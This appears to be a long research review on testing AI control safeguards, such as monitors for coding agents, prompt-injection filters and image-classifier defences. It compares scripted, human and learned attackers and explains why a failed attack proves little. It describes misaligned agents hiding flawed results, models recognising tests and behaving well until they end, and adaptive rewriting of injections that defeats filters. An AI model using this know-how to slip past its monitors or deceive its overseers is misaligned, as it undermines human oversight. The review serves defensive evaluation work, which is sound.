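# Scripted, human and learned attackers in tests of AI control safeguards

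## Safeguards, attackers and the terms of a test

AI control is the practice of limiting the harm an AI system can do if it is working against its overseers. Developers use safeguards, such as monitors that review the system's actions and permissions that restrict what it can access, and test them by attacking them. The attacks may come from a fixed list, a group of people, or another AI model. A safeguard that holds against one kind of attacker may fail against another, so readers need to know which kind was used to interpret a test result.

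*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype monitor for the AI agents that write code inside Google DeepMind. After each coding task, the monitor checks the record, sorts suspicious events by type of threat, and passes them to people for review. By June 2026 it had covered a million tasks. Most of the events it flagged happened because the agent had misunderstood something or had been too eager to reach the user's goal, not because of hostile intent.

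The developers cannot tell from those million tasks alone how well the monitor would do against an agent that meant harm. One of the figures Shah and Flynn track is recall, the fraction of misaligned behaviour that the monitor catches. Computing it requires knowing how much misaligned behaviour there was, including whatever the monitor missed. A tester gets round this by planting the misbehaviour, and then has to decide who plays the bad agent. The tester could replay a stored set of sabotaged code changes, or an engineer could write the agent's moves by hand. A second model could also play the agent, either instructed to get a harmful change past the monitor or trained with a reward each time it succeeded. The monitor might catch every stored change and still miss the engineer's.

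### What counts as a safeguard

A safeguard, or defence, is any measure under test that is meant to prevent, detect or stop harmful behaviour. In monitoring, a person, a program or another model reviews the system at work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists inputs, outputs, written reasoning and internal activity as things a monitor can look at. Access control limits the tools, files and accounts the system can use. Containment, or sandboxing, runs the system in a closed environment so that any damage stays there. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, which matters most when the danger comes from the user.

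Most safety work aims to train a model that will not try to cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes AI control as a second line of defence. Its measures should limit the damage if that training fails and the model is misaligned, meaning that it knowingly acts against its developer's intent.

Shah and Flynn would let a monitor review low-risk, reversible actions after the fact, but would have it block the most dangerous actions before they happen. Tests of an after-the-fact monitor therefore have to measure how long the response takes as well as whether the monitor detects the attack, because an attack caught an hour late may already have caused harm.

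### The parts of a test

Every test of a safeguard depends on a threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. In a threat model for the coding agent, the agent might be trying to slip a security flaw into the company's software. It knows that a monitor exists but has not seen the monitor's instructions. It can edit code but not the monitor's logs. It has one try, because an agent that fails loses its access. If the tester lets the agent read the monitor's instructions or gives it fifty tries, the result applies to a different threat model.

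NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly classifies attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The goal may be to disrupt a service, make the system produce wrong output, extract private information, or get around restrictions on the system's use. Some attackers can only send queries, while others can change documents that the model will read, tamper with its training data, or alter the model itself. Their knowledge ranges from full knowledge of the system, including its weights (a white-box attack), to almost none (a black-box attack).

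Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a more formal version in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, which is about jailbreaks, though they mean the idea to apply more widely. They define a threat model as a triple, *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*). The success criterion, *s*, is a function that returns 1 if the system's response to a request is the undesirable behaviour and 0 if it is not. *D* is a distribution over the goals an attacker might pursue, and *C* covers the conditions (constraints, resources and information). Together with a rule for counting repeated attempts, these determine the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from *D*. The tester estimates this probability from a limited number of trials and reports the estimate as the attack success rate.

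Nobody has direct access to *s* while the test is running, so the tester relies on a judge, the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Some judgements are easy, and a program can check whether a file left the sandbox. But whether a chatbot's answer gives real help with something dangerous is a matter of degree, and two careful people may disagree about it. A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining undesirable behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus", which a judge could apply without error but which would measure nothing of interest.

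The attempt budget is the number of tries the attacker gets, along with the time and money it may use. It can greatly change the result. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and the tries are independent. With twenty tries against the same safeguard, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. "Attack success rate" can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of tasks on which at least one attempt works, so the tester has to say which. The rate also varies from one session to the next, and Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, suggest running the test repeatedly to get a ballpark value.

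Safeguards can also disrupt legitimate work. A monitor that blocked every action would bring the attack success rate to zero and make the agent useless. Srivastava and colleagues treat this as a classification problem, in which a false negative lets a real attack through and a false positive blocks or flags something harmless. A tester who reports only false negatives leaves out information that developers need. In AI control, deciding what counts as harmless takes some thought. An agent that accidentally deletes a user's data is not an attacker, but developers still want to catch it, and Shah and Flynn mention such deletions as something a live monitor helps them deal with. Whether flagging one counts as a false positive or a success depends on what the tester set out to measure.

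### Four kinds of attacker

A scripted attacker is a set of attacks, or a procedure for producing them, that stays fixed regardless of the defence. A human red team is a group of people who try to defeat a safeguard within agreed rules. A learned attacker is an AI model that produces its own attacks, and it can be either prompted or trained. A prompted attacker is instructed to attack, with no change to its weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets). A trained attacker has had its weights updated to make its attacks succeed more often.

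These definitions depend on what happens during the test, not on where the attack originally came from. Most of the difficulty in sorting real cases comes from confusing the two.

When a tester fixes the goal but leaves the tactics free, as in "get this particular change accepted, however you like," the test uses a human red team if a person chooses the tactics and a learned attacker if a model does. Fixing the goal does not make the attack scripted, because every attacker in a test has some goal. Chouldechova and colleagues rightly separate the distribution of goals from the method of attack.

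A test is scripted if a team replays, word for word, an attack that a skilled person from another team wrote a year before. The attack's author never saw the new defence and cannot revise the attack when it fails. A test is also scripted if a developer trains an attacker, saves the attacks that worked, and reuses them as a test set. Such a set may be far better than anything the developer's staff would have written, and it is cheap to rerun, but if every attack in it fails, the developer learns only that those stored attacks no longer work.

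Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish direct attacks from transfer attacks. In a direct attack, the attacker develops its attacks on the system under test. In a transfer attack, it develops them on another system and then brings them over. Replaying a stored attack against a new defence is usually a transfer, but a transfer need not involve a script. An attacker may be trained on a substitute model and then write new attacks against the real target.

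Teams that combine people and models are harder to classify. If a person reads each failure, thinks of a new approach, and has the model write thirty versions of it, the team is closer to a human red team with a good tool, because the person is doing the strategic work. A person who writes one set of instructions and then leaves the model to run has set up a prompted attacker, since every prompted attacker runs on a prompt that some person wrote. Many arrangements fall in between, and a single label would leave out what matters about them. Testers do better to record who chose the approach, who wrote the attacks, and who decided what to try next.

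A search program that makes small changes to an attack, checks how the target responds, and keeps the changes that help does not fit well into any of the three categories. It is not a scripted attacker in the sense used here, because its attacks change in response to the defence even though its code stays the same. Nor is it a learned attacker, unless a model writes the candidate attacks. Like a good human or learned attacker, it adapts, which can mean either designing an attack around a known defence or revising it between attempts.

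### Outsiders and insiders

Researchers have run scripted, human and learned attackers against the same defences mostly in two settings, jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help it should refuse. Prompt injection places instructions in material that an AI agent reads, to divert the agent from its user's task. For example, a web page that an assistant opens to summarise might contain an instruction to send the user's files elsewhere. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, since it also uses "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user. NIST traces many of these weaknesses to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so whoever controls the data can try to pass it off as instructions.

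In both settings, an outsider attacks a model, and the developer wants the model to resist. In AI control, the feared attacker is the model itself. Shah, Irpan and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the adversary is the user, from misalignment, where the adversary is the AI. For misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, like an employee who already has a key to the building. The two cases can overlap. In their example, a misaligned model might recruit a malicious person to help it. An agent hijacked by a prompt injection also has an insider's access while it serves an outsider's purpose.

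Most of the evidence that compares kinds of attacker therefore concerns outsiders, but at least its lessons about how to search for weaknesses should carry over to AI control. Shah, Irpan and colleagues give the red team in a misuse test extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a loosened detection threshold, because a real adversary may put in much more effort than the testers can. They also keep the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. This reasoning applies whether the adversary is a person or a model, and they expect to stress-test their safeguards against misalignment in a similar way. Many monitors are themselves AI models, and Casper and Mindermann describe monitors as vulnerable to adversarial attack, so a search method that finds holes in a chatbot's refusals has a fair chance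 of finding holes in a monitor.

Attackers also differ in what they know and want. An outsider often has only a chat window or a document that an agent might open, while a coding agent starts with legitimate access to the code and perhaps to internal documents that describe the monitor. It may also be harder to tell whether the coding agent has achieved its aims. A tester can usually say whether an injected instruction made an assistant send an email. But in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026), Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on AGI safety and alignment, gives the example of an agent that presents flawed results and hides the flaws, so that the people who rely on it reach wrong conclusions. A judge might need weeks to establish that such an attack had taken place.

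Attackers also differ in how many attempts they get. A jailbreaker who fails can often open another account and try again, while an agent that triggers the alarm once may lose its access for good. But agents can act faster and on a larger scale than any single rogue employee, as Kahn points out, and a company may be running thousands of copies of the same model, so they may still get many attempts. Companies therefore need to adjust the practices they use against disloyal staff. Shah told Kahn that his team borrows a lot from these practices, and added that "AI is systematically different from humans." For example, companies usually tie permissions to a person's job, but a single agent may do the work of several jobs within minutes.

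Members of a human red team know that the exercise is a test and attack anyway, but a deployed model inclined to misbehave might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often detect when they are being tested. The tester therefore cannot rely on running the deployed model under the monitor and waiting for it to attack. The tester needs a substitute attacker, and a reason to think that the substitute is at least as dangerous as the deployed model.

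## What an attacker's failure proves

If a substitute attacker spends a week on a monitor and gets nothing past it, the developer has evidence that the monitor stops that attacker. This isn't enough to conclude that the monitor works, because a working monitor must stop every attacker the threat model allows.

### The worst case

Let *d* be a defence and *A* the set of attackers that the threat model allows. Against *d*, each attacker *a* causes some expected harm, E[*h*(*d*, *a*)], averaged over tasks and over chance. A deliberate adversary will pick whatever works best, so the developer wants to know the largest of these values:

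*V*(*d*) = max over *a* in *A* of E[*h*(*d*, *a*)]

If *h* is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, *V*(*d*) is the attack success rate of the best allowed attacker. Testers can run only a subset of attackers, *S*, so they measure *V*ₛ(*d*), the highest success rate within *S*. The best attacker in *S* cannot do better than the best allowed attacker, so *V*ₛ(*d*) ≤ *V*(*d*). Sampling error aside, a test gives a lower bound on how vulnerable the defence is.

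An attacker's success is therefore stronger evidence than its failure. If a developer claims that no allowed attacker succeeds more than 5% of the time, a single attacker that succeeds 20% of the time refutes the claim. If the best attacker in *S* succeeds 1% of the time, the best attacker in *A* could still succeed 1% or 90% of the time. The result supports the claim only to the extent that *S* contains an attacker nearly as good as the best one in *A*.

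A defence may score well in a test because few harmful inputs exist, or because the attacker was bad at finding them. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) analysed this problem in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, using image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with tiny changes to a picture. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the defence's "obscurity" to the attacker used. One defence, which cleans up images before classification, kept 75% accuracy under the kind of attack its designers had used, but a stronger search reduced this to 0%. They suggest that testers ask whether the test would have found a weakness if there had been one.

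Running more ordinary tests does not close this gap. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary searching for one may find it quickly.

### How a weak test can rank defences wrongly

The lower bound would do little damage if every defence fell short of its measured score by the same amount. Developers could still pick the better of two. But the gap differs from one defence to another. Take two defences and three families of attack, with the share of attempts that each defence lets through:

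| | Family X | Family Y | Family Z | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 1% | 2% | 70% | 70% |
| Defence 2 | 10% | 12% | 15% | 15% |

When the attacker is a script that can use only X and Y, Defence 1 does much better than Defence 2, with attacks succeeding 2% of the time rather than 12%. But an attacker who can use Z gets through Defence 1 70% of the time, so Defence 2 is much better in the worst case. Defence 1 would rank first only if the threat model ruled out Z, for instance because Z needs access that the attacker cannot get.

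In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found a reversal of this kind among defences against prompt injection. They took a benchmark's fixed, hand-written attack and had a language model rewrite the injections over six rounds, guided only by how often each version worked. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, rewriting raised the attack's success rate from 0.0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions. The rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4% against DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions to those that fit the user's request, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against ProtectAI, another filter. PIGuard therefore fell from first place to last. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, PIGuard stayed ahead of DRIFT, at 4.6% against 9.0%, so the ranking also depends on the model that the defence protects.

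Even the 28.0% is a lower bound. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used a different set-up and gave their attacker PIGuard's confidence scores as feedback. The attacker reached a 71% success rate against the filter.

### Combining attacks task by task

A tester who has run several attacks has to combine them into one result. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, one attack succeeds on tasks 1 to 30 and another on tasks 31 to 60. A tester who reports the best single attack will report a success rate of 30%, but an adversary who uses the right attack for each task will succeed on 60%.

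In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) therefore recommend taking the best attack for each input and then averaging. The tester finds the highest attack success on each task and averages these figures over all tasks. The result is never lower than the average success of the strongest single attack, and the two are equal if the attacks all succeed on the same tasks. Readers can't tell from published averages whether this is the case, so the tester needs to keep a record for each task. Carlini and colleagues add that this method ends claims that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y. They also observe that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined figure.

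The choice of method affects how to read published comparisons. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the highest success rate that any single attack reached against each defence. On one small model, that rate averaged 21.7% across defences for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. If different attacks broke different tasks, an adversary with access to all of them would exceed both rates.

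A tester who combines results this way assumes that the adversary can tell which attack suits which task, or can try them all. A coding agent that gets only one try may be unable to do either. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who plants text without knowing what the user will ask for, so they score each injection across all the requests that might lead an agent to read it. Under a threat model like theirs, the tester should report the 60% in the example as an upper limit on what the two attacks could achieve together.

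### "No attack worked, so the safeguard is sound"

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which a language-model agent tried to extract secrets held by another model, revising its strategies over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before delivery and leaked nothing across 15,000 attacks.

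That result shows the filter is sound only if the attacker was strong enough, had realistic access and put in enough effort, and the judge scored the attempts correctly. If a developer is 80% sure of each of these four conditions, and they are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 41%.

The attacker's strength is the hardest of these to establish. Breaking the other defences is some evidence of it, but skill at persuading a model may not help much against program code. Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is strongest against everything. If another attacker gets through under the same threat model, the assumption that the first was strong enough is false. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and changing the number of turns it took did not help. A newer attack, limited to only 25 queries,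 broke 6 of the 80. Testers can also check their attacker in advance by running it against a deliberately broken copy of the defence. If it fails there too, its failure against the real defence is not evidence that the defence works.

The assumption about access fails if the real adversary can see or change something that the tester's attacker could not, such as the monitor's instructions. It can also fail on the defender's side, if the defence reads different material in the test than it will in use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a test that changed only the text supplied to one internal slot of the defence and kept the attack, the prompts, the defence and the judge the same. Depending on that text, the defence had a significant benefit in three of four conditions or in none. A stronger attacker would not have exposed this problem, so the tester has to check that the material matches.

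Effort is easier to check, because the tester can double it. If twice as many rounds produce more successes, the first test stopped too early. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a study of defences for models whose weights anyone can download, adopts the rule that testers should respond to a failed attack by searching harder, and should give the defence no credit for the failure. When the testers for *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, find no universal jailbreak for a model, they report a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one, if one exists.

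Tests of AI control need particular care in deciding how much effort the tester can spend. An agent may have only one try at an attack, but the tester may need thousands to find the best attack the agent could make. If the tester also had only one try, the result would depend on the tester's luck.

Errors by the judge can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the model that graded jailbreak attempts refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses. At least 152 of those were successful attacks, which a tester would have missed by counting the grader's refusals as failed attacks. For the output filter, one would want to know what counted as a leak. If the judge and the filter both looked only for a secret's exact wording, both would miss a paraphrase, and the filter would get a perfect score. Rechecking a sample by hand can expose such errors. Nasr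 and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand because automatic judges can be fooled.

Even with these checks, a failed attack does not prove that a defence works. Nasr and colleagues write that an empirical evaluation can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken. A proof would put an upper bound on the worst case. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are possible, but the ones they discuss cover only particular inputs and small changes to them. For prompt injection, Ma and colleagues describe two defences, CaMeL and ROPE, that track where information came from. Rewording an injection cannot defeat these defences if their policies are correctly specified, but the policies then need testing too.

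### Kerckhoffs's principle

A standing rule in computer security is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used." A test that follows Kerckhoffs's principle gives the attacker the full design of the safeguard.

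Secrecy helps somewhat. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that an attacker who does not know a system's design must first work it out, but they object to making secrecy the main protection. Nasr and colleagues measured how much secrecy helped MELON, a defence against prompt injection that relies on a hidden prompt. Their attack succeeded 95% of the time with knowledge of the defence and 76% of the time without it, so a developer who had relied on secrecy would still have had a broken defence.

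The principle allows some secrets, such as the key to a cipher. Carlini and colleagues require that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks and that an attacker be unable to extract it by querying the system. If a monitor reviews a random tenth of an agent's low-risk actions, its operators can reasonably keep each day's selection secret. The monitor's written instructions are less suitable as a secret because engineers have read them, the agent may come across them in the company's files, and a new version would need fresh tests.

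### How strong the test attacker should be

Carlini and colleagues ask testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who will spend as long as it takes to develop the best attack. Athalye and colleagues see no point in artificially capping the adversary's computing power. They regard a defence that takes ten seconds to break as no stronger than one that takes one second.

Critics reply that few such adversaries exist. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue from real-world evidence that people who attack machine-learning systems use simple tactics rather than the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks billed as "real-world" and finds, among other problems, that some would not have served a real attacker's goals.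 It recommends precautions that take fewer resources. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the same objection for network intrusion detection systems, where most defences against gradient-based attacks take many resources and bring little benefit.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that one successful attack can show that a measure is insufficient, but no observation can show that a measure is unnecessary, because an attack that has not happened might still happen. People therefore add precautions in response to new fears, and nothing leads them to remove any. They can justify almost any burden by invoking "a sufficiently motivated attacker". Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to memorise 4,525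 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi.

This is a good argument against adopting every safeguard that might be needed against a worst-case attacker, but a weaker one against testing with a strong attacker. A developer can learn that a safeguard fails against a well-informed adversary and still decide that the risk is too small to justify a better one. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that when attacks are unlikely and errors do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy may not be worthwhile. But the developer has to know what a strong attacker can do to make that decision sensibly.

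The simplicity of past attacks also does not show that a safeguard will face only simple ones. Attackers have little reason to try harder methods while easy ones work, and Herley accepts that a weakness may go unexploited because an easier route exists. Language models have made sophisticated attacks easier. The attacker in *AutoDojo* had no access to the target's weights and no information about which defence it faced. It needed only a rented model and a way to count its successes, yet it raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0%.

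The same experiments partly support the complaint about lost usefulness. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half on every model. CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, caused the largest drop on four of the five models. But Progent, which controls the agent's permissions, lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points and held the adaptive attack's success rate to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini. A developer who had tested only with the fixed attack might have accepted PIGuard's drop in task completion and got much less protection.

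Testers can answer much of Herley's objection by stating the conditions under which a safeguard should make a difference. They can run one attacker with the access and budget they expect in practice, and another that knows the design and has far more time. If only the second gets through, the developer knows that the safeguard depends on the adversary's ignorance or lack of effort, and can judge whether to rely on that. For an outside attacker, that judgement rests partly on what criminals have done before. There is little such history for coding agents, but the developer has the model and can measure some of what it knows and can do.

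## Fixed attack scripts

A developer who wants to test a monitor often, or compare it with other monitors, usually starts with a scripted attacker. The attacks are already written, so anyone can run them, and they are the same for every safeguard. A scripted suite also needs goals for the attacks, an environment to run them in, and a judge. For the monitor of coding agents, the suite might consist of a few hundred recorded coding tasks, some with a sabotaged change inserted, and a program that counts how many of these changes the monitor flags.

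### How a suite is built

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a leading test suite for prompt injection, has four simulated environments for an AI agent: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a Slack messaging workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. Each contains dummy data and tools for reading and changing it. Some of the data, such as the body of an email, has placeholders where the suite can insert an attack.

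AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as sending the user's money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 629 test cases. The office workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, so it accounts for 240 of these cases.

The attack is a text template with a gap for the attacker's goal. A program fills the gap and puts the text in the placeholders. With the most effective template, an agent built on GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases.

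The judge is also a program. It compares the environment before and after the agent acts and checks, for instance, whether the money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

An attack can also fail because the agent is not capable enough to carry it out. One injection task in the travel environment, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information, succeeded in 0% of cases. The agent often managed only one of the two. AgentDojo can check whether the agent is able to do an injection task at all by running it as if the user had asked for it (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026).

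Debenedetti and colleagues made it simple for other researchers to add attacks, tasks and defences to AgentDojo because, they argue, it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack without being robust. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025) fixed bugs, removed some low-quality tasks, and added new attacker goals and a new environment. But testers can also run the suite unchanged. Inspect Evals' ready-made version of *AgentDojo* includes only one attack, so a tester who adds no others is using a fixed script.

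### What scripts do well

Scripts are cheap to run. A tester can start the Inspect Evals version with a single command and needs no skill at writing attacks.

Fixed scripts also give every safeguard the same test. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through AgentDojo's four environments and scored them all by the same rules. If one model does worse than another in such a test, the difference isn't due to the attacker's skill or effort. A human red team, by contrast, might have learned something from the first model that helped it against the second.

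Scripts are particularly good at catching old faults that return. Suppose a developer rewrites a monitor's instructions to catch more data theft, and the monitor then stops flagging deleted logs. If one of the stored attacks deletes a log, the developer will find out the same day.

Other people can rerun a script and check the result. AgentDojo's leaderboard gives a 47.69% attack success rate against a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, but the Inspect Evals version of the test gave 31.4% with the same model and attack. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were closer, at 7.31% and 8.5%. Inspect Evals lists several differences between its version and the original, including the code that runs the agent, but does not attribute the gap to any of them. A one-off attack by a red team would not have exposed this discrepancy.

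### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Image classification shows how much a standard procedure can achieve. By 2020, researchers had published many defences against the tiny changes to a picture that fool a classifier, and other researchers had broken most of them. The designers of each defence had usually chosen the attacks and settings used to test it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a procedure that needs no tuning.

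AutoAttack combines four attacks and succeeds if any of them fools the classifier. Three use the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make an error more likely. The fourth tries random changes and keeps those that help. Like other search programs, AutoAttack is not strictly a scripted attacker, but its settings are the same for every defence, so it has many of a script's strengths and weaknesses.

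Croce and Hein ran it on 49 classifiers with no random component. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the designers had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower in 13 cases and more than 30 points lower in 8. One classifier fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Using several attacks mattered because their results could differ widely. On another classifier, one of the gradient attacks left accuracy at 89.48%, while a second reduced it to zero.

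The designers knew their own defences and could choose any attack, but AutoAttack, which was not adapted to those defences, nearly always did better. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the ultimate attack.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes the leaderboard as the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind. *RobustBench* excluded three types of defence for which AutoAttack was unreliable, including those that behave randomly, because such defences often make standard attacks fail without being much more robust.

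Croce and colleagues also added an automatic warning for suspicious results. One classifier had a claimed accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. The random attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, which suggested that the gradients were misleading. When they restarted the random attack 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.4%. The leaderboard therefore also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has reached by any method.

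People still used AutoAttack on defences it could not reliably test. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a defence that picks at random among several classifiers whose gradients are misleading. Its accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an attack designed for this defence. The defence would not have qualified for RobustBench, but anyone can download and run AutoAttack, and Boytsov and colleagues found its warning about randomised defences easy to miss.

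Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found the same problem in a published defence. The defence makes several noisy copies of each image and combines the classifier's predictions for them. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on a standard set of small images. An attack that accounted for the noise and the way the predictions are combined cut this to about 11%. Croce and Hein, who wrote AutoAttack, were among the paper's co-authors.

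Running the original test on a deliberately broken copy of the defence would have exposed the problem. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on such a copy, the test found an attack only 60% of the time, although an attack was always possible.

Attacks written for a single defence can contain errors that go unnoticed, because often only the people who wrote them have checked them, while many people have run and checked a popular script. In an earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' report, a bug let the attack change images by ten times the permitted amount, which made the defence look weaker than it was. One of the defence's designers found the mistake.

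### The DARPA intrusion-detection tests

Intrusion detectors resemble AI monitors more closely than image classifiers do. They read network traffic or a computer's logs and raise an alarm when they find signs of an attack. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran scripted tests of detectors funded by DARPA, the US military research agency.

For the 1998 test described in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues simulated an Air Force base because they could not share recordings of a real military network. Software imitated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending email, browsing the web and editing documents. The researchers inserted more than 300 instances of 38 kinds of attack into this traffic. Each kind took between a week and a month to develop, so attack scripts may take a lot of work to write even when they are easy to run.

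Six research groups received seven weeks of data with labelled attacks for adjusting their detectors, then ran them on two more weeks of unlabelled data that included some new kinds of attack. At a limit of ten false alarms a day, the best detectors caught 63% to 93% of the familiar attacks, depending on the category. They missed about half of the new attacks in two categories, those that gave an outsider access to a machine and those that disrupted a service.

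The organisers put more weight on new attacks in 1999. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports that the best systems detected 72% of old attacks and 19% of new ones, again at no more than ten false alarms a day. Every system missed 10 of the 58 kinds of attack completely. The organisers had also redesigned some old attacks to evade the 1998 detectors. Many detectors missed slow network scans, for example, because their rules raised an alarm only for fast ones.

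If the organisers had used only attacks that the developers had already seen, they would have measured the 72% but not the 19%. A script can therefore measure how well a detector handles unfamiliar attacks if its authors withhold some attacks from the detector's developers. Once the developers have seen those attacks, the organisers need new ones.

John McHugh, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised the tests at length in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000). He objected first to the simulated traffic, because nobody had shown that a detector would raise as many false alarms on real traffic. The simulated base also seemed far too quiet. McHugh estimated its average traffic at a few tens of kilobits per second, compared with about 500 for a single university building with some 100 workstations. Since the organisers counted false alarms per day, the same detector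 might produce ten or a hundred times as many on a busier network.

The choice of attacks was also unrealistic. The organisers used roughly similar numbers from each of four categories, although scans were by far the most common in practice. The overall detection rate for that mixture is therefore a poor guide to performance in use. Most of the 1998 attacks targeted a handful of machines, so a participant could have improved its score by watching only those. McHugh thought the letter of the rules would have allowed this, though he accused nobody of doing it.

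Later work supported his worry about the simulation. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data*, found quirks in the simulated traffic that could help a detector spot attacks for the wrong reasons. When they mixed in real traffic, five detection methods caught fewer attacks.

If engineers write the sabotaged code changes for a test of an AI monitor by hand and a model writes the honest ones, the monitor may learn to tell them apart by style. It would then do well in the test but badly against a model that sabotages code in its usual style.

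McHugh still considered the Lincoln data the only substantial collection researchers could use for repeatable comparisons. By the time Lippmann and colleagues wrote up the 1999 test, more than 90 sites had downloaded all or part of the 1998 data. Some were using it to develop new detectors, so any quirks in the data could shape those detectors too.

### Attacks written for earlier models

An attack may depend on details of the model it was written for. Debenedetti and colleagues found that their attack template succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases when it contained no names, but in only 23.7% when it addressed GPT-4o as Claude. A tester who reused the attack on a different model and forgot to change the name could mistake this drop for better security.

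Developers also train newer models to resist known attacks, which may explain some of the difference between GPT-4o's 47.69% on the leaderboard in 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 7.31% in 2025. The newer model may be better at resisting prompt injection in general, or only at resisting this one template. A tester has to write new attacks to find out which.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. This model was much better than its predecessor at resisting attacks that testers had used before, and its AgentDojo results were among the best.

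CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for the model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and tested them on other user tasks from the same workspace. The strongest new attack had a success rate of 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

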